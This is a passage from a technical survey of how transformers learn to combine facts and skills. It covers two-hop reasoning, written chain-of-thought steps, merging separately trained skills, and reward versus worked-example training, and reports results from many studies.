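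Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. To memorize everything, it must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop examples. If it looks up one fact and then the other, it needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Training includes a mild penalty on large weights, which eventually favors the solution that stores less. As this account predicts, models generalized sooner with a stronger penalty or with a higher ratio of two-hop examples to single facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes part of the account. It finds that models follow the same reasoning path on in-distribution questions before and after grokking. On this view, grokking only connects memorized facts to a structure already in place.

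The second copy also explains the failure on held-back facts. A transformer processes its input layer by layer, and each layer has its own weights. The model looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so a fact has to be stored in the upper layers before it can serve as a second hop. Training doesn't put the held-back facts there. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites an analysis in which Johnston and Belrose similarly conclude that a model often has to learn each fact twice when it doesn't write out the steps. The paper adds that writing out the steps avoids this.

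Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, located the failure more exactly. With long enough training, their answer-only models could combine a held-back fact as the first hop with a fact from the larger group as the second. They never succeeded when the first hop came from the larger group and the second was held back. Ye and colleagues then took some facts from the larger group and removed only the training examples that used them as second hops. The models failed on new questions that needed those facts as second hops, even though training still used them as first hops. The parity models were similarly unable to include a bit at a step where they had never included it before.

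Models trained on answers alone can sometimes generalize to held-back facts. Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities, for example by age. These models generalized because they could look up both ages at once in the same layers. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the upper four layers of the two-hop model the same weights as the lower four, so that both hops could use the same stored facts. The model then learned to answer out-of-distribution questions without any written steps, although much more slowly than in-distribution ones.

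Large pretrained models have the same difficulty. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning four of them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts. All four recalled the single facts perfectly and answered new two-hop questions well with a chain of thought, but without one they did no better than chance. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on two-hop questions about birth years. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 percent accuracy, and most of their advantage over guessing vanished when 500 tokens of other text came before the question.

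### Writing the bridge entity first

Yao and colleagues trained the same eight-layer design to predict e₂ and then e₃ instead of e₃ alone, which is step prediction with a one-step trace. The model reached near-perfect in-distribution accuracy within about 4,000 training steps, compared with several hundred thousand for the answer-only model. Out-of-distribution accuracy started to rise later but also became high. The exact figures they give are for a two-layer version, which scored 99.4 percent out of distribution and 100 percent in distribution after 20,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

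When models were trained to write the steps, a smaller share of two-hop examples could make them generalize out of distribution sooner, as long as the share was not too small. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for in-distribution questions with answer-only training. A model that writes the bridge entity doesn't need a second copy of every fact, so perhaps it needs the two-hop examples mainly to learn the procedure.

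In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) independently found the same contrast, using a 12-layer transformer and 1,000 invented entities. They left a tenth of the entities out of all the composed training examples and tested the model on those entities. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with partial credit for sorting.

| Task on held-back entities | Answers only | With written steps |
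|---|---|---|
| Find the highest or lowest of three | 91 | 96 |
| Sort three | 18 | 92 |
| Sort four | 4 | 83 |
| Follow two relations | 0 | 100 |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0 | 1 |

In the last task, the model first listed the entities that met each condition and then named the one on both lists. For entities that were not in the composed training examples, it wrote the lists correctly 93 percent of the time but almost never found the shared entity. It found the shared entity every time when that entity was in those examples. Writing out the steps did not help when one of the steps failed to generalize.

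### A bound with one term for the steps and one for the answer

Yao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Let X be the question, C the written steps and Y the answer, and suppose that a share α of the test questions is out of distribution. The bound concerns the generalization error, which is the average loss on test questions minus the average loss on training questions. With N training examples,

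error² ≤ (2R²α / N) × [ KL(P_test(C | X) ‖ P_train(C | X)) + E_C KL(P_test(Y | X, C) ‖ P_train(Y | X, C)) ]

Here R limits how widely the loss can vary, P_test is the distribution of out-of-distribution questions, and E_C is an average over the steps those questions require. The bound is zero if both KL terms are zero. The first term measures how much the choice of steps differs between training and test, and the second measures how much the answer differs given the steps.

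The bound assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, that in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions do not overlap, and that the model has already mastered the in-distribution ones. To conclude that written steps produce generalization, Yao and colleagues also have to assume that both KL terms are close to zero. They justify this by noting that the model has practiced each subtask in training. But it practiced the held-back facts only as single questions. The experiment tests whether facts learned that way carry over to longer questions, which the bound cannot establish.

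The bound also doesn't prove that answer-only training must fail, because the error can be low even when its upper limit is high. The model with shared layers, for example, learned from answers alone and still generalized.

### The two-stage circuit

Yao and colleagues used two methods to find out how the trained models reach their answers. The logit lens decodes the activity at a middle layer as if it came from the last layer, which reveals the token that activity makes most likely. Causal tracing swaps in activity from a different input, as Merullo and colleagues did with attention heads. Here the other input is the same question with one token changed, such as the first relation. The researchers drop a piece of activity from their circuit diagram if swapping it leaves the prediction unchanged.

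In the answer-only model, the bridge entity appears at layer 5, at the position of the first relation, and later layers look up the second fact. This circuit matches what Wang and colleagues found, and it forms only for in-distribution questions.

The model that writes its steps works in two stages. In the first, the bridge entity appears at the position of the second relation, at layer 3 for in-distribution questions and layer 5 for out-of-distribution ones, and the model writes it down. In the second, the model reads the bridge entity back as input and combines it with r₂ to find e₃, and e₁ and r₁ no longer affect the result. The tracing indicates that the model uses the step it wrote, although a model trained on traces can in principle ignore a written step and work from the original question, as in the string task with "abc".

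Yao and colleagues suggest that finding the bridge entity at layer 3 instead of layer 5 helps by leaving more layers for the second hop. Their diagram makes this unlikely, because the model writes the bridge entity first and then does the second hop in a new pass through all eight layers. The two-layer model learned the same two-stage procedure and scored 99.4 percent, so depth does not seem to be the constraint.

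The logit lens is also limited as evidence because it can detect a bridge entity that the model does not use. Ye and colleagues could decode the bridge entity from their answer-only models 92.1 percent of the time for facts in the larger group, at a point when the models had memorized their training data but could not yet answer new two-hop questions.

Ye and colleagues devised a stricter test. They took the activity that seemed to represent the bridge entity in one question and inserted it into another question with a different second relation. If the activity represents France, for example, inserting it into a question that ends with "has the currency" should produce "euro". This worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation, and only after the models had begun to generalize. Momennejad and Raileanu recommend this kind of check for a reusable component. The models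 that passed it had learned without written steps, and Yao and colleagues did not report the same test for models trained with written steps.

### Mistakes in the bridge entity

Real training data contain errors, so Yao and colleagues replaced some entities in the two-hop examples with wrong ones. The table shows the two-layer model's accuracy on out-of-distribution questions after 20,000 steps.

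| Share of two-hop examples with an error | Only the answer is wrong | Only the bridge entity is wrong | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| 5 percent | 97.8 | 51.3 | 53.7 |
| 20 percent | 77.6 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| 40 percent | 49.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Training on a wrong bridge entity does far more harm than training on a wrong answer. The model learns a false first hop, and because its next prediction starts from that entity, it can also learn a false second hop.

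Forgetting the facts themselves explains only a small part of this. With 5 percent of the bridge entities wrong, the model still recalled 99.4 percent of the held-back facts when asked about them singly, but it answered only about half of the two-hop questions that used them. With 40 percent wrong, it recalled 77.0 percent of the single facts but answered almost none of the two-hop questions. In one example, the model gave the right entity for e₁ and r₁ alone, but when the same pair opened a two-hop question, it gave a wrong entity that had appeared with that pair in a faulty training example. The model therefore learns the first hop of a two-hop question partly separately from the single fact.

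### Three hops and real questions

A model trained on one-hop and two-hop facts could not answer three-hop questions. Yao and colleagues then split each three-hop question into two overlapping two-hop questions, and the model did well on these. It could follow all the relations but could not extend its procedure by one step. After they added three-hop examples to the training data, accuracy rose above 90 percent both in and out of distribution, and the circuit gained a third stage.

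This is a failure of length generalization. It may be partly due to the architecture, since GPT-2-type models learn a separate representation for each position in the text, and a three-hop question with its answer is longer than anything in the two-hop training data. The arithmetic models that generalized to longer numbers used designs that avoid this problem.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on 100,000 math problems and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1 percent before fine-tuning, 22.8 percent after training on answers alone and 74.0 percent after training on full solutions. Qwen2.5-3B scored 14.6, 19.2 and 78.8 percent. The gains from full solutions are large, but many of the training problems were rewritten versions of problems from GSM8K's training set, so the test does not show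 that the models combined skills in new ways.

Errors also had a very different effect here, barely lowering the score. Yao and colleagues corrupted the mathematical expressions in the solutions by skipping steps or changing results. In a shorter training run, Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.4 percent with clean solutions and 68.8 percent with the most corrupted ones. The small transformer had to learn its facts from the training examples, whereas Qwen could already do arithmetic and may have learned mainly to write out a solution. Experiments with irrelevant traces raise the same possibility.

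The closest real-world counterpart to the two-hop experiment used facts from Wikidata, an online database. Yao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write the bridge entity and then the answer, and tested it on 2,320 questions for which it had recalled both facts but failed to combine them. They report no accuracy, only an example in which the model should have written "the United States" and then "Washington, D.C." Its first token was "Washington", so it gave the right answer but skipped the step it was trained to write.

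### Recombination, or two separate lookups

Once the model has written "France", it only has to combine "France" with "located in" to get "Europe", which resembles a question it has already practiced. Arguably, written steps replace a question the model cannot answer with two that it can, rather than teaching it to combine facts. The three-hop result supports this view, since the model could do every part of the task but could only arrange the parts in the two-step pattern it had practiced.

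But the noise experiments show that a model has to learn to perform the two lookups. A model can recall a fact when asked about it directly and still fail to retrieve it inside a longer question. The model trained on clean traces learned to pick out the first relation, write the result, and then apply the second relation to that result while ignoring the start of the question. It did this with facts it had never used in any chain.

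Whether this counts as recombination depends on what we treat as a primitive. If each fact is a primitive, the model recombined known primitives, because the pairs of facts in the test were new. The answer-only model also did this on the in-distribution questions, which paired facts in new ways. Writing the bridge entity let the model combine facts that had only appeared alone in training. If the primitive is the act of following a relation, the test provides little evidence of recombination, because nearly every pair of relations had appeared in training. Testing that would require holding back pairs of relations, as Abedsoltan and colleagues did with pairs of bits.

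Yao and colleagues' best answer to the objection is an experiment that removes the written step. They took models trained with the bridge entity and ran the question through the same layers twice, with a placeholder where the bridge entity would go. The models never wrote e₂ but could still predict e₃ from the activity at the placeholder. This suggests that training on steps produced an operation the network could apply to its own internal result as well as to text. However, Yao and colleagues do not report the accuracy or whether the experiment included held-back facts, and they do not compare the result with an answer-only model run through its layers twice.

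Such a comparison would matter because Wang and colleagues got answer-only models to generalize by having the upper layers share weights with the lower ones. Both hops then use the same weights, so the model can retrieve a fact for the second hop even if it never used that fact there in training. Writing down the bridge entity has the same effect in an ordinary transformer, because the second lookup then goes through the same layers as the first.

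## Chains of thought taught one skill at a time

The two-hop models that learned to write the bridge entity had trained on many two-hop questions. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned language models on traces for single skills, then tested them on tasks that need two skills, for which the models had seen no traces.

### Stopping after the first skill

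Three of the skills involve letters. One is to find the letter of the alphabet that follows the last letter of a string. Another is to look up a letter's ASCII value, the number that represents it in a computer, and multiply it by a constant. The third is to take one letter from each of several names and join them. In one composed task, the string ends in z and the constant is 5. The alphabet wraps around, so the next letter is a. Its ASCII value is 97, so the answer is 97 × 5 = 485.

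Yin and colleagues also used a writing task that requires one sentence to contain both a literary device, such as an oxymoron, and a rhetorical one, such as a circular argument. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5 7B and the older Llama 2 7B, on 500 traces for joining letters and 100 for each of the other skills.

When Qwen trained on ordinary traces for both the next letter and multiplication, it got only 3.6 percent of the composed problems right. Every response contained the working for multiplication, and none contained the working for the next letter. The training traces help explain this. Each one works through a single skill, gives the answer and ends. If t₁ and t₂ are the traces for the two skills and q is the question, a composed solution has probability

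p(t₁, t₂ | q) = p(t₁ | q) × p(t₂ | q, t₁)

Training on one skill at a time makes a model more likely to produce a trace directly after a question. No example shows a second trace following the first, so the model learns to stop after one.

Ordinary traces don't always combine this badly. Models given the same kind of training scored 60.9 percent on joining letters and finding the next one, and 72.1 percent on joining letters and multiplying. On the second task, only 32.1 percent of responses showed the working for both skills in the learned format, so the model must often have done the multiplication in some other way.

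### Practice at continuing

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose changes only the format of the single-skill examples. In some examples, the model writes its trace and answer between tags that mark an early part of a solution. In the others, the researchers insert an early part after the question and fill it with random letters, about as many as a real trace would have. The model then writes its trace and answer between tags that mark the final part. For these examples the loss is

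−log p(t | q, r)

where r is the string of random letters. The model thus practices each skill both at the start of a solution and after something else. At test time, the researchers supply the first tag and let the model write a part, then supply the final tag and let it continue.

The table shows Qwen's percentage scores on the composed tasks. "One model" means a single model trained on both skills, and "merged" means the researchers trained two models and combined their weights. The writing scores count only sentences that met every criterion.

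| Composed task | One model, ordinary traces | One model, new format | Merged, ordinary traces | Merged, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter, then multiply | 3.6 | 96.3 | 70.4 | 95.4 |
| Join letters, then next letter | 60.9 | 63.3 | 54.8 | 19.2 |
| Join letters, then multiply | 72.1 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Literary and rhetorical devices | 42.0 | 49.0 | 29.8 | 39.6 |

For a single model, the new format raised the average on the three letter tasks from 45.5 to 78.0 percent, but almost all of the gain came from the first task. The model also had help at test time, because the second tag signals that another part should follow. That help is not enough by itself, since the average fell to 40.3 percent when Yin and colleagues kept the tags and test procedure but replaced the random letters with real traces from other examples of the same skill. They suggest that the model then learns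 to copy the first part into the second.

Because random letters contain no useful result, this training can't teach the model to use what it wrote in the first part. But the multiplication needs the letter found there. Qwen probably learned to use its earlier output in pretraining. This may be why Llama 2 did so much worse with the same format, scoring 18.7 percent on the first task and less than 7 percent on the other two letter tasks.

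*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* offers a theoretical account of when separately practiced steps combine. Its bounds imply that

R ≤ (Bk / log 2) × Σᵢ (Rᵢ + dᵢ)

where R is the expected loss on the final answer of the composed task, k is the number of tokens in each step, B is the largest possible loss on one token and Rᵢ is the expected loss on step i as practiced in training. The last term, dᵢ, limits how much that loss can change when the step occurs inside the composed task. Low loss on each skill is therefore not enough if the skill appears in an unfamiliar setting. With ordinary traces, the second skill always follows a question in training but follows another trace in the test. Random letters plausibly reduce this mismatch, although Yin and colleagues did not measure it.

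The format also helped a little on a task that chains all three letter skills. A single model scored 86.7 percent with it and 82.3 percent with ordinary traces, although its training examples had at most one part filled with random letters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen scored 42.2 percent with only a few worked examples in its prompt, 44.6 percent after training on ordinary single-skill traces and 46.5 percent after training with the new format. The MATH result is weaker evidence of recombination because the skills overlap and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar combinations.

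### Merging separately trained skills

Merging makes it possible to combine skills without training on all their data together. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the original model and θᵢ for the weights after training on skill i, the merged model has weights

θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ αᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Yin and colleagues chose the factors αᵢ on validation problems for each task. Merged models with ordinary traces scored 70.4 percent on the task where the jointly trained model had scored 3.6, so separate training does not necessarily make skills harder to combine. But the new format made merging much worse on the task of joining letters and finding the next one, where 17.7 percent of responses contained both skills. A common error in merged models was to write the first part and nothing after the second tag.

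Other work has found merging far less effective for facts. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, taught models who was married to whom and where each spouse lived, then asked where a person's spouse lived. Like Yin and colleagues, they used LoRA, storing each set of facts in a separate adapter, a small set of changes to a model's weights. With the two adapters combined, accuracy stayed below 10 percent, even when the models were prompted to reason step by step. Models that learn both sets of facts in a single training run can combine them if they write a chain of thought.

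Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a one-layer transformer. An adapter that changes one fact adds a matrix pqᵀ to the weights, where q picks out the internal activity for a question such as "X's spouse" and p replaces the old answer with the new one. If h is the activity for the two-hop question, two adapters together add

(q₁ · h) p₁ + (q₂ · h) p₂

to the output. This is a mixture of the two separate answers, and at no point does the first answer become the input to the second lookup. The proof doesn't cover models that have many layers or write their steps, so the experiments are the better evidence for those.

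The letter skills may merge more easily because they are general procedures learned from traces, whereas the adapters in the second study stored invented facts. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) still describes combining independently trained adapters as difficult, and proposes letting a new adapter draw on the old ones without changing them.

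### Answers as targets and answers as checks

Yin and colleagues used rejection sampling to train the combined model on a few composed problems that had correct answers but no traces. The model wrote ten solutions to each problem. The researchers used the answers only to check these solutions, kept one per problem that reached the correct answer, and trained the model on the solutions they kept.

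Rejection sampling worked far better than training on the answers themselves. Qwen scored 72.1 percent on joining letters and multiplying after ordinary single-skill training. Further training on 100 bare answers cut its score to 12.7 percent, while using the same answers for rejection sampling instead raised it to 89.0 percent. The new format reached 88.4 percent, so it no longer had an advantage on this task.

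The format mattered more when a model rarely succeeded. On a task that combined finding the next letter with multiplying, rejection sampling raised the accuracy of merged Llama 2 models from 16 to 72 percent with the new format but lowered it from 2 percent to zero with ordinary traces. The method needs correct solutions to train on, and models with ordinary traces produced very few.

### Leaving out steps

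In the letter tasks, a trace either covered a whole skill or was absent. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead varied how much of each trace they kept. They trained small transformers to count the paths through a row of open and blocked positions, and to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list. For the list 48, 49, 26, 47, the answer is 2. The trace for this task goes through the numbers in order and records the longest increasing subsequence that ends at each number, along with the longest so far. They also fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a pretrained model, to recover linear equations from data and apply them to new values.

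The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The new problems differ in length in the first two tasks and in the number of variables or equations in the third.

| Task | Answers only, familiar problems | Answers only, new problems | Full traces, familiar problems | Full traces, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting paths | 83 | 21 | 100 | 81 |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 97 | 14 | 99.5 | 75 |
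| Equations, first version | 39 | 2 | 100 | 95.9 |
| Equations, second version | 49 | 12.6 | 95 | 90.5 |

More data did not close the gap on the first two tasks. With 10 million examples, answer-only models were nearly perfect on familiar lengths but reached only about 30 percent on new ones. Models with full traces reached between 55 and 75 percent on new lengths with 1,000 to 10,000 examples. If anything, this comparison understates the advantage of traces, because the researchers also checked the intermediate values that those models wrote. The equation results are weaker evidence about generalization, since the answer-only models had not mastered the familiar problems either.

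The models were trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and tested on lists of 10, so this isn't length generalization in the usual sense, where test lists are longer than any in training. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute the success of full traces partly to overlap, because the trace for 10 numbers is identical to the first ten steps of some trace for 16 numbers. But their formula counts an overlap only if all ten steps match. With 50 possible numbers, there are about 10¹⁷ lists of ten, and 10 million training lists could cover at most one in ten billion of them, so such matches can't explain 75 percent accuracy. The models more likely learned a step that works on lists they have not seen.

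When Wang, Huang and colleagues deleted steps at random, keeping 70 percent of them still helped on new lengths, but keeping only 30 to 50 percent hurt. This result alone doesn't show that finer steps are better, because random deletion makes a trace irregular as well as shorter, and the model can't predict which step to skip next. In preliminary tests, deleting a fixed portion also reduced accuracy on new problems.

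How much a missing step lowers a trained model's accuracy depends on the reasoning trace. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), researchers randomly deleted 10 percent of the steps from long reasoning traces and retrained models on the rest. Accuracy clearly fell with traces from gpt-oss-120b but barely changed with traces from DeepSeek-R1, which contain more redundant steps.

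Repeating information can also help. In the equation task, the full traces restate the relevant variables and equations before using them. Without these restatements, accuracy on new problems in the first version fell from 94.7 to 12.6 percent, and accuracy on the training problems fell below 44 percent. The string-operation experiments in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* also depended on traces that recorded the current state.

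### Compressing steps

*Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) shortens traces in a regular way, so the size of a step can be studied without the irregularity of random deletion. The problems are chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications in which numbers wrap around at 23, so 24 becomes 1. The table shows three ways to work through a problem that starts at 1, multiplies by 3, 4 and 2, and then subtracts 1.

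| Format | Written working |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 × 3 = 3, then 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 × 2 = 1, then 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Composed | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 × 2 − 1 = 0 |
| Implicit | 3 × 4 = 12, then 1 − 1 = 0 |

The composed format shows every operation but omits every second result. The implicit format also omits every second operation, so the model has to perform it without writing it down.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on chains of 8, 16 and 24 operations and tested them on chains of 32 to 104. Coarser steps needed more training data to reach the same accuracy, but with enough data, composed steps sometimes did better than explicit ones. On chains of 96 operations, Llama 3.2 3B scored 90.5 percent with composed steps and 79.1 percent with explicit ones, while Qwen2.5 3B scored 92.3 and 94.5 percent. A shorter trace gives a model fewer places to make a mistake, which may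 offset the greater difficulty of each step.

Compression also affects whether repeating data helps. Matsutani and colleagues compared training on 384,000 examples once with training on 6,000 examples 64 times, using the same amount of computation. Both compressed formats gained more from the larger set than the explicit format did. When only 6,000 examples were available, repeating them improved models trained on composed traces but made those trained on implicit traces worse on long chains, even where accuracy on the training lengths stayed high. One would expect this if the models memorized results whose operations they weren't shown.

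The order of steps also mattered. A forward trace calculates from the first value to the last. A backward trace starts from the quantity in the question and keeps substituting until only the first value remains. Both generalized from chains of 8 and 16 operations to longer ones, although backward traces needed more data. A hierarchical trace, which works on separate chunks and then combines them, did not generalize. It requires the model to hold several unfinished results at once. The problems were simple chains, so this finding may not apply to problems that naturally divide into parts.

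### Splitting a compressed step

A model trained only on pairs of operations has no example of a single operation by itself. Matsutani and colleagues tested whether such a model could still perform a single operation by giving it chains with an odd number of operations, which leave one over after the pairs. Models trained on compressed traces handled long even chains but scored near chance on odd ones.

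The researchers then used reinforcement learning on odd chains of 9 to 15 operations, rewarding only correct answers. The models learned to solve much longer odd chains. Their responses grew longer and then shorter, as if the models had tried single steps throughout before returning to pairs with one single step at the end. The same reinforcement learning did not improve a model trained only on answers. Kong and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning helped models trained on three-step traces perform single steps and new combinations.

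One solution complicates the claim that the models had split their steps. After training on composed traces, Llama got the right answer for the leftover single operation, but it did so by adding a multiplication by 1 to make another pair, writing 10 × 1 + 2 = 12.

A pretrained model with 3 billion parameters can surely add 2 to 10, so its failure on odd chains doesn't mean it lacked the operation. It had learned a format with no place for a single operation. Similarly, Qwen could find the next letter and multiply, but it stopped after one skill. Step size and order mostly affected how much data the models needed and how far they could extend a chain. But whether a model used a skill it already had could depend on whether the trace allowed another skill to follow.

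## Functions and programs: learning to combine from worked examples or from rewards

A model that knows two skills may not be able to combine them, and researchers disagree about how to train it to do so. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn to combine skills from outcome reward on composed tasks, and that imitating correct solutions to those tasks is not enough. By contrast, *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) found that models learned to combine operations from worked examples, and that outcome reward then added little.

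This is part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. A common test is pass@k, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yuan and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues in which reinforcement learning improved pass@k when k was small, but the lead over the original model narrowed as k grew. If the original model finds the same solutions with enough attempts, reinforcement learning probably hasn't taught a new skill.

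### Reward on two-function problems

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string, for example by removing its vowels or doubling each character, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage of training, each prompt contained a string and the code of one function, and Llama 3.1 8B worked out the output. The researchers kept the correct solutions, removed the code from the prompts, and trained the model on the resulting examples, about 116,000 in all, so it had to memorize what each function did. This method, called rejection fine-tuning, is much like the rejection sampling that Yin and colleagues used.

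From then on, the model received only the function names. In one problem, it must give the output of func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function removes vowels, which gives "htk". The next doubles each character, giving "hhttkk", and the last alternates lower and upper case, giving "hHtTkK".

In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning with outcome reward. One copy of the model trained on single functions, another on pairs and a third on a mixture. None trained on worked solutions to composed problems. The problems in this stage used only some of the 25 functions, and the test problems used the others, which had appeared in training only one at a time.

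Rewarding the model for solving single functions raised its accuracy on them to about 90 percent, but accuracy stayed below 25 percent on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Rewarding it for solving pairs raised accuracy from about 5 to 30 percent on chains of three functions and from 1 to 15 percent on chains of four, although it had never trained on a chain longer than two. Solving unseen pairs requires the model to recombine functions it has learned, and solving the longer chains also requires it to generalize to lengths it hasn't trained on.

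Training on the composed problems did not have this effect without reinforcement learning. When Yuan and colleagues instead used rejection fine-tuning on pairs, repeatedly training the model on its latest correct solutions, accuracy on chains of three improved by less than 1 point. Both methods use the same problems and check only the final answer, but rejection fine-tuning discards wrong solutions, while reinforcement learning trains the model to make them less likely.

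The models' mistakes suggest why that could matter. The researchers had another language model classify the responses to three-function problems. After rejection fine-tuning on pairs, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its failures, typically by handling only one function, and misread how the functions fitted together in more than a third. Given the string "htoek", a model trained only with rejection fine-tuning just alternated the case and answered "hToEk". After training with rewards on pairs, the model never ignored the composition. It got 28.1 percent of the problems right, and most of its failures came from a mistake inside a single function.

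These errors could also mean that reward on pairs partly undid Llama 3.1 8B's tendency to stop after one function, rather than teaching it to combine functions from scratch. The model had surely seen many nested function calls in pretraining, and the first stage then trained it on 116,000 examples that end after one function. Qwen stopped too early after training on similar single-skill traces.

On chains of five functions, the model rewarded on single functions and pairs led the first-stage model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. On one- and two-function problems, the gap instead shrank with more attempts, as in the work by Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new skills because they used tasks the original models could already do.

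The training also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. Some models learned the basics of Countdown in the first stage and then received rewards only on string problems. With three numbers, accuracy was about 17 percent without the reward stage, 20 percent after reward on single string functions, and 35 percent after reward on single functions and pairs. A model with the same reward training but no Countdown basics failed completely. With four numbers, the best model solved about 6 percent of puzzles. The string problems contain no arithmetic, so the models must have transferred something more general, perhaps an ability to combine operations or just a habit of continuing after the first step.

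### Worked examples that need both steps

Ma and Anand used a harder task, in which the model has to find the operations itself. It sees three pairs of grids and must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The program counts as correct if it also works on 22 other pairs. The programming language has 119 primitives, and the original models could not solve any of the composed tasks.

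One program is hupscale(rot90(I), width(I)), where I is the input grid. It rotates the grid a quarter turn, counts the columns of the original, and stretches the rotated grid horizontally by that number, so a 2 × 2 grid becomes 2 × 4. The program has depth 2 because its outer function uses the results of other functions. The worked examples are programs like this one, so they show which operations to use but not the intermediate grids.

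Some depth-2 programs don't need two steps. Flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which one primitive can do. Ma and Anand call such a program reducible. A program that recolors a grid and rotates it is irreducible, because no single primitive does both. Two steps can also look like one if the grids in the prompt are all symmetric, since mirroring and recoloring them gives the same result as recoloring alone. Ma and Anand therefore picked prompt grids that rule out as many one-step explanations as possible.

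The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 450 single-step programs and 100 programs of depth 2. The table shows the percentage of new depth-2 tasks that the model solved within 64 attempts.

| Depth-2 training programs | Prompt grids chosen to rule out one-step answers | Ordinary prompt grids |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| Reducible | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The 18.3 percent average excludes one of seven runs, in which training failed. Including that run lowers the average to 16.4 percent but doesn't change the pattern. Equivalent programs made the training data nearly useless here, whereas Pruthi and colleagues found that equivalent chains can make a test of recombination too easy.

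Success rose with the number of irreducible examples. Without any, the model solved no depth-2 tasks, but it solved 8.7 percent with 50, 24.1 percent with 150, and 33.6 percent with 250, averaged over three runs. Single-step examples could not replace them, since a model trained on 1,000 single-step programs still solved no depth-2 tasks. But adding 450 single-step programs to 100 depth-2 programs raised the score from 7.6 to 20.4 percent, though each score comes from a single run.

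These scores allow 64 attempts. In one run with 250 examples, the model solved only 5.5 percent of tasks on the first attempt. Ma and Anand regard the results as partial but real generalization because the solved tasks covered 139 of the 427 pairs of primitives in the test. But the 250 training programs could contain many of those pairs, so this coverage is not strong evidence of recombination. Results also depended heavily on the outer primitive. The model solved 68 percent of tasks whose outer step was horizontal stretching and none whose outer step was cropping.

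Irreducible examples mattered much less in ordinary language than in programs, perhaps because the model already knew how to combine facts. Ma and Anand fine-tuned models on 500 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions are meant to require facts from two passages, although some need only one. On questions that needed both passages, models trained on questions of the same kind had an F1 score of 0.791, compared with 0.752 for models trained on questions that needed only one.

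Reinforcement learning did little for the grid programs. Starting from a model trained only on single steps, it produced no real solutions to depth-2 tasks. Starting from the model trained with 100 depth-2 examples, it raised pass@64 by 2.1 points, but this gain disappeared at 512 attempts. Reward on depth-3 tasks barely changed success on them, from 1.0 to 1.2 percent. Adding 250 worked examples of depth 3 to the supervised training raised success to 9.2 percent.

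### Extending a skill that is already there

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, also found that training with rewards worked only when the model already had some ability to combine steps. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on arithmetic that wraps around at 11, so 7 + 5 = 1, with made-up symbols in place of the numbers. The model had to either apply a series of steps to a number or recover the starting number from the result.

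A composed problem links several simpler problems, and each one after the first uses the previous answer. In the first part of one example, an unknown number times 5 equals 5, so the number is 1. In the second part, that answer plus another unknown number equals 1, so the second number is 0.

One group of models received worked solutions to both single-part and two-part problems, and the other received only solutions to single-part problems. Both groups then trained with outcome reward on problems with three to five parts. The first group improved substantially on these problems, but the second did not improve, even though it had learned the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this finding is in tension with the string-function results.

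Another of their experiments shows how much rewards can help when the worked solutions offer a choice of methods. Some models learned only to work forward from the start of a problem, some only to work backward from the end, and some learned both. Working forward suits problems that ask for a result, and working backward suits those that ask for the starting number. The worked solutions had two to five steps, and the test problems had six to nine. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved on the first attempt.

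| Solutions in the supervised data | Before reward | After reward on 2–5 steps | After reward on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The model trained on both methods quickly learned which one to use for each kind of problem. It then became more accurate at applying them, but only when the reward stage included longer problems. The forward-only model never learned to work backward. In this experiment, reward selected and strengthened methods from the worked solutions, and the researchers saw no new ones emerge.

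### Reward needs some successes to start from

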